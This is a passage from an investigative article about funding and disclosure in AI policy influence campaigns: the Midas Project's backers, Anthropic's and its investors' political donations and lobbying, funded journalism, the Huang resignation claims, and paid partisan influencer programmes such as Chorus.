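The group became better known in June 2025 with "The OpenAI Files", which it compiled with the Tech Oversight Project. Fortune (2025) described it as a long collection of concerns about OpenAI's leadership, governance and commitment to safety. The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), accused Sam Altman of lying repeatedly to board members. This is the language of a campaign group, and Model Republic is best read as a campaign group's publication too.

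Both groups said they had received no funding or other support from Anthropic or any other competitor of OpenAI, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). A later Verge article, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. OpenAI still demanded a list of the Midas Project's funders.

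OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, found it suspicious that the group had appeared around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never taken Musk's money, Futurism reported. That would put its founding in about March 2024, weeks after Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon was roughly right about the date. But many people were angry with OpenAI that spring, so the timing is very weak evidence of who funded the group.

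Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, asked a better question, quoted in The Decoder, about whether the critics' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors." At least one of the Midas Project's backers does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. This doesn't contradict what the group told The Verge, because a shareholder in Anthropic is separate from the company. The fund's known grant to the group is small and two years old, and Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter asking all AI developers, including Anthropic, to pause work on more powerful models.

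The Midas Project has also criticised Anthropic. In March 2025 it noticed that the company had removed from its website safety commitments it had made to the Biden administration, and TechCrunch reported this.

Model Republic now publishes at least one writer besides Johnston, so the group has presumably grown, but the 2024 figures don't show who paid for that. The group is a 501(c)(3) charity, so it must make its annual return public but can leave out its donors' names. As with Build American AI, anyone who wants a full list of donors has to rely on what the group chooses to disclose.

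### Which findings depend on trusting the publisher

Whatever the Midas Project's motives, anyone can check where a link goes and look at the other public evidence. WIRED connected exc.to with Urban Legend in 2022, two years before the Midas Project existed. The Internet Archive holds the old contract terms, and Trending Politics itself put the "Sponsored" labels on its articles.

The group's views could affect which campaigns it looked for and how it described them. The headline of Model Republic's article is only about who paid to promote Nvidia's sales to China, although attacks on "woke" AI companies were just as prominent a theme. Johnston and Dowdell have also concentrated on the side of the dispute they oppose. A watchdog that investigates one side will find only that side's abuses, even if everything it publishes is true. Dowdell deserves credit for mentioning the three promoted articles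 that urged caution about AI, since they are awkward for the Midas Project.

No outlet or researcher seems to have published an independent check of the link data by early December. Radauskas and Udinmwen brought the findings to a larger audience, but their coverage doesn't make the findings more likely to be true.

Someone could quickly check the posts listed in Dowdell's data explorer by picking 50 at random and following their links. If all 50 passed through mycreator.studio, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the listed posts were wrong. This should work even if Urban Legend shuts down the tracking address, because adding a plus sign to a Bitly link shows where it leads. But the check would not find campaigns that Dowdell missed or left out. To find those, someone would have to repeat the search on X, ideally someone who doesn't share the Midas Project's views.

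### The case against Anthropic's backers

The commentator Kevin Bass made the most sweeping version of the counter-charge on X in September. Bass (2026) starts with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Bass values them at $500 million in early 2025 and over $7.7 billion some 16 months later. The argument then runs as follows:

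1. The foundation is the main source of money for a network of groups that warn about AI or test how dangerous models are.
2. When Anthropic grows, the foundation can give these groups more.
3. Their warnings make Anthropic's models seem more powerful and create demand for regulation that suits Anthropic.
4. Anthropic grows further, and the groups cannot afford to let it fail.

Crozier (2026) made a more modest version of the charge in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, alleging that Anthropic's allies fund groups that warn about AI.

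None of this requires anyone to lie, because a donor only has to pick people who already share its views and help them to be heard. Urban Legend says it matches creators with campaigns in much the same way.

The financial connection is real, but the third step is doubtful. Public fear of AI can also lead to rules that cost Anthropic money, as it did in June when the government restricted the company's new models. An investor who cared only about the shares would do better to fund praise for AI. Moskovitz's grantmakers began supporting work on AI risk in 2015, six years before Anthropic was founded, so the shares can't be the original reason for that support.

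Bass goes too far in claiming that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. Its largest announced grant, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by TED. It is still fair to ask any evaluator whether its donors own shares in the companies it evaluates.

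### Anthropic's donations and lobbying

Anthropic's own political spending is a stronger argument than Bass's network. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and it gave another $20 million in July. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists export controls on AI chips among the group's priorities. Anthropic is therefore paying for advocacy on the same question the influencers were posting about. Its $40 million is about 140 times the $288,000 that two dozen influencer campaigns would cost in the invented example.

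Public First Action is also a dark-money group. The New York Post called it a super PAC (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026), but it is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit like Build American AI. We know about Anthropic's $40 million because the company announced it. The group said in June that it had raised over $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given at most a quarter of that by then. The rest came from other donors, whose names the group can keep secret.

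Anthropic says that nobody may use its donations to influence the election of a candidate. Koltai found in federal filings that Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to three super PACs. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because the group could have paid all of that with other donors' money, which was easier to do while Anthropic covered other costs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to the network's super PACs, according to Sledge.

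Koltai reports that the super PACs, like Leading the Future, ran ads that supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience, without mentioning AI. Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a Democrat who ran for Congress in New York and lost. Earle says groups close to Anthropic spent $10 million on the race, which would be nearly half of the two networks' combined spending on it.

Campaign Legal Center criticises political spending by AI donors, including Anthropic, OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz. But Leading the Future's network, on the other side, received $125 million, about three times what Anthropic and Amodei gave.

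Anthropic also spent more than Nvidia on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). AI companies' spending rose sharply again in the third quarter (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Lobbying totals are public, but they exclude whatever a company spends through other groups.

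### Paying for journalism and videos

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places young reporters in newsrooms and gives grants for articles. One of its main funders is Coefficient Giving, which distributes Moskovitz's money. In *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Tani (2026) calls Tarbell close to the AI safety movement and reports that it pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027.

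Tarbell's reporters have worked at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge. People at those outlets said that their own editors supervised the reporters, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Critics answered that the newsrooms were accepting free labour from one side of an argument. These claims can both be true, because Tarbell can affect the news without editing articles. Paying for more reporters on AI risk leads to more articles about it. Still, an editor who can reject or change a story is a real safeguard that followers reading a creator's sponsored post don't have.

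Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the newsletter that searched for Innovation Council Action's missing $100 million. Transformer discloses on its website that Coefficient Giving supports it. That connection is a reason for caution, though the filings Transformer cited are public.

AI safety groups pay video creators and podcasts too. The Future of Life Institute openly offers grants to creators who cover AI risk. ControlAI sponsored a 2025 video by the science channel SciShow about losing control of AI, and SciShow acknowledged the sponsorship. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Moskovitz's grantmakers have supported heavily, produces its own podcast and sponsors other people's shows. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI seem unlikely to be acting on Anthropic's behalf, because they want to stop companies from building superintelligence.

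Other payments are less open. In the New York Times article *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, Bensinger and Thompson (2026) identified over 100 people whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 per post for videos about the cost of living. One posed as a struggling Texan called Drew, then admitted that he didn't live in Texas. The article also mentions similar campaigns this year, including one that paid ordinary people to call for tighter AI regulation.

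In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026). That gives the group an obvious motive to have paid for the three Urban Legend campaigns that urged caution about AI. But motive is no better evidence against Public First Action than against Nvidia, and no public evidence connects the group to those posts.

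### The claims about the Huang scandal

In late November the financial blog ZeroHedge, which has often published conspiracy theories, tied Anthropic's backers to a New York Times columnist and to the calls for Jensen Huang's resignation. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised the claims in *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助* (2026) and included replies from some of the organisations.

The claim about Huang rests mainly on a 9 November article in which Transformer's editor called for Huang to resign. Huang resigned three days later. Moskovitz's money helps pay for Transformer, so a publication supported by an Anthropic investor did take a position against Huang.

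However, as Model Republic noted, the Financial Times had already broken the story late the previous week. A report that US intelligence suspected a chief executive's lover of spying would have led to calls for a resignation regardless of who funded Transformer. The editor also published the article openly, under the newsletter's name. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or its investors gave the Financial Times the story, paid anyone to spread it or asked Transformer for the article.

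The complaint about the columnist, Jasmine Sun, is stronger. Sun received $50,000 in the first half of 2026 from a programme for journalists run by Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Omidyar Network bought $1.5 million of Anthropic shares in 2024, and they were worth over $55 million when trading began on 19 November. The day before, The New York Times published an article by Sun on what Anthropic's employees believe, without mentioning the grant.

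Omidyar Network says its journalists have full editorial independence. Tarbell, which had also supported Sun, says it paid only for an August article on data centres, which disclosed the grant. 凤凰网 found no direct evidence that an investor interfered. But many readers would want to know about a recent $50,000 grant from one of a company's investors, and the article could have disclosed it in a sentence at the end.

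### Chorus and the Democratic influencers

Secret payments to influencers also occur on the left and outside AI. Chorus, a nonprofit that grew out of Good Influence, an influencer marketing firm, launched days after Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. It ran the programme that offered Democratic influencers up to $8,000 a month. Taylor Lorenz, who also exposed Build American AI's offers to creators, revealed in WIRED that the money came through the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large liberal dark-money group.

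Lorenz described the contracts in Current Affairs' *How Top “Progressive” Influencers Compromised Their Independence*. Creators could not name the funder and needed approval to say publicly that they were in the programme. They attended messaging sessions and could not criticise one another or use Chorus's money for content outside its policy agenda. Some participants responded that Republicans had built such networks first and that Democrats needed their own.

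Chorus had more control over its creators than Urban Legend seems to have. A creator who dislikes an Urban Legend campaign can skip it and lose one fee, while a creator paid monthly has to worry about losing the whole income. Lorenz and the interviewers worried that creators who depend on the money will avoid subjects that might annoy their funders. They did not claim that Chorus told creators what to say about particular subjects.

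Lorenz's funding is a counterexample. Lorenz exposed the Sixteen Thirty Fund's programme even though Omidyar has disclosed a gift to the fund and supports a journalism fellowship that Lorenz belongs to.

| Programme | Is the donor named? | Is the payment labelled? | Who chooses the message? | Known sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Legend's AI campaigns | Mostly not | Rarely | The client picks the article and the creator writes the post | None |
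| Build American AI's offers to creators | The group's donors can stay secret | Two creators labelled their posts but left out the group's name | The agency supplied a message and a sample script | $5,000 per video offered |
| Public First Action | Anthropic is, others need not be | Its super PACs must label their ads | The group and its super PACs | Over $80 million raised by June, then $20 million more from Anthropic |
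| Tarbell's journalism grants | The main donors are | In at least some articles | Reporters and their editors | $10 million pledged |
| Chorus | Mostly not | The contracts restricted disclosure | The creator, within the contract's limits | Up to $8,000 a month per creator |

Nobody can say which side has spent more in total, because the cost of the influencer campaigns and much of the dark-money groups' spending are unknown. Anthropic has announced its own donations, whereas the clients behind most of the influencer campaigns have not identified themselves. But Public First Action, which received Anthropic's money, doesn't have to itemise what it spends on public education, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the $40 million has gone to influencers.
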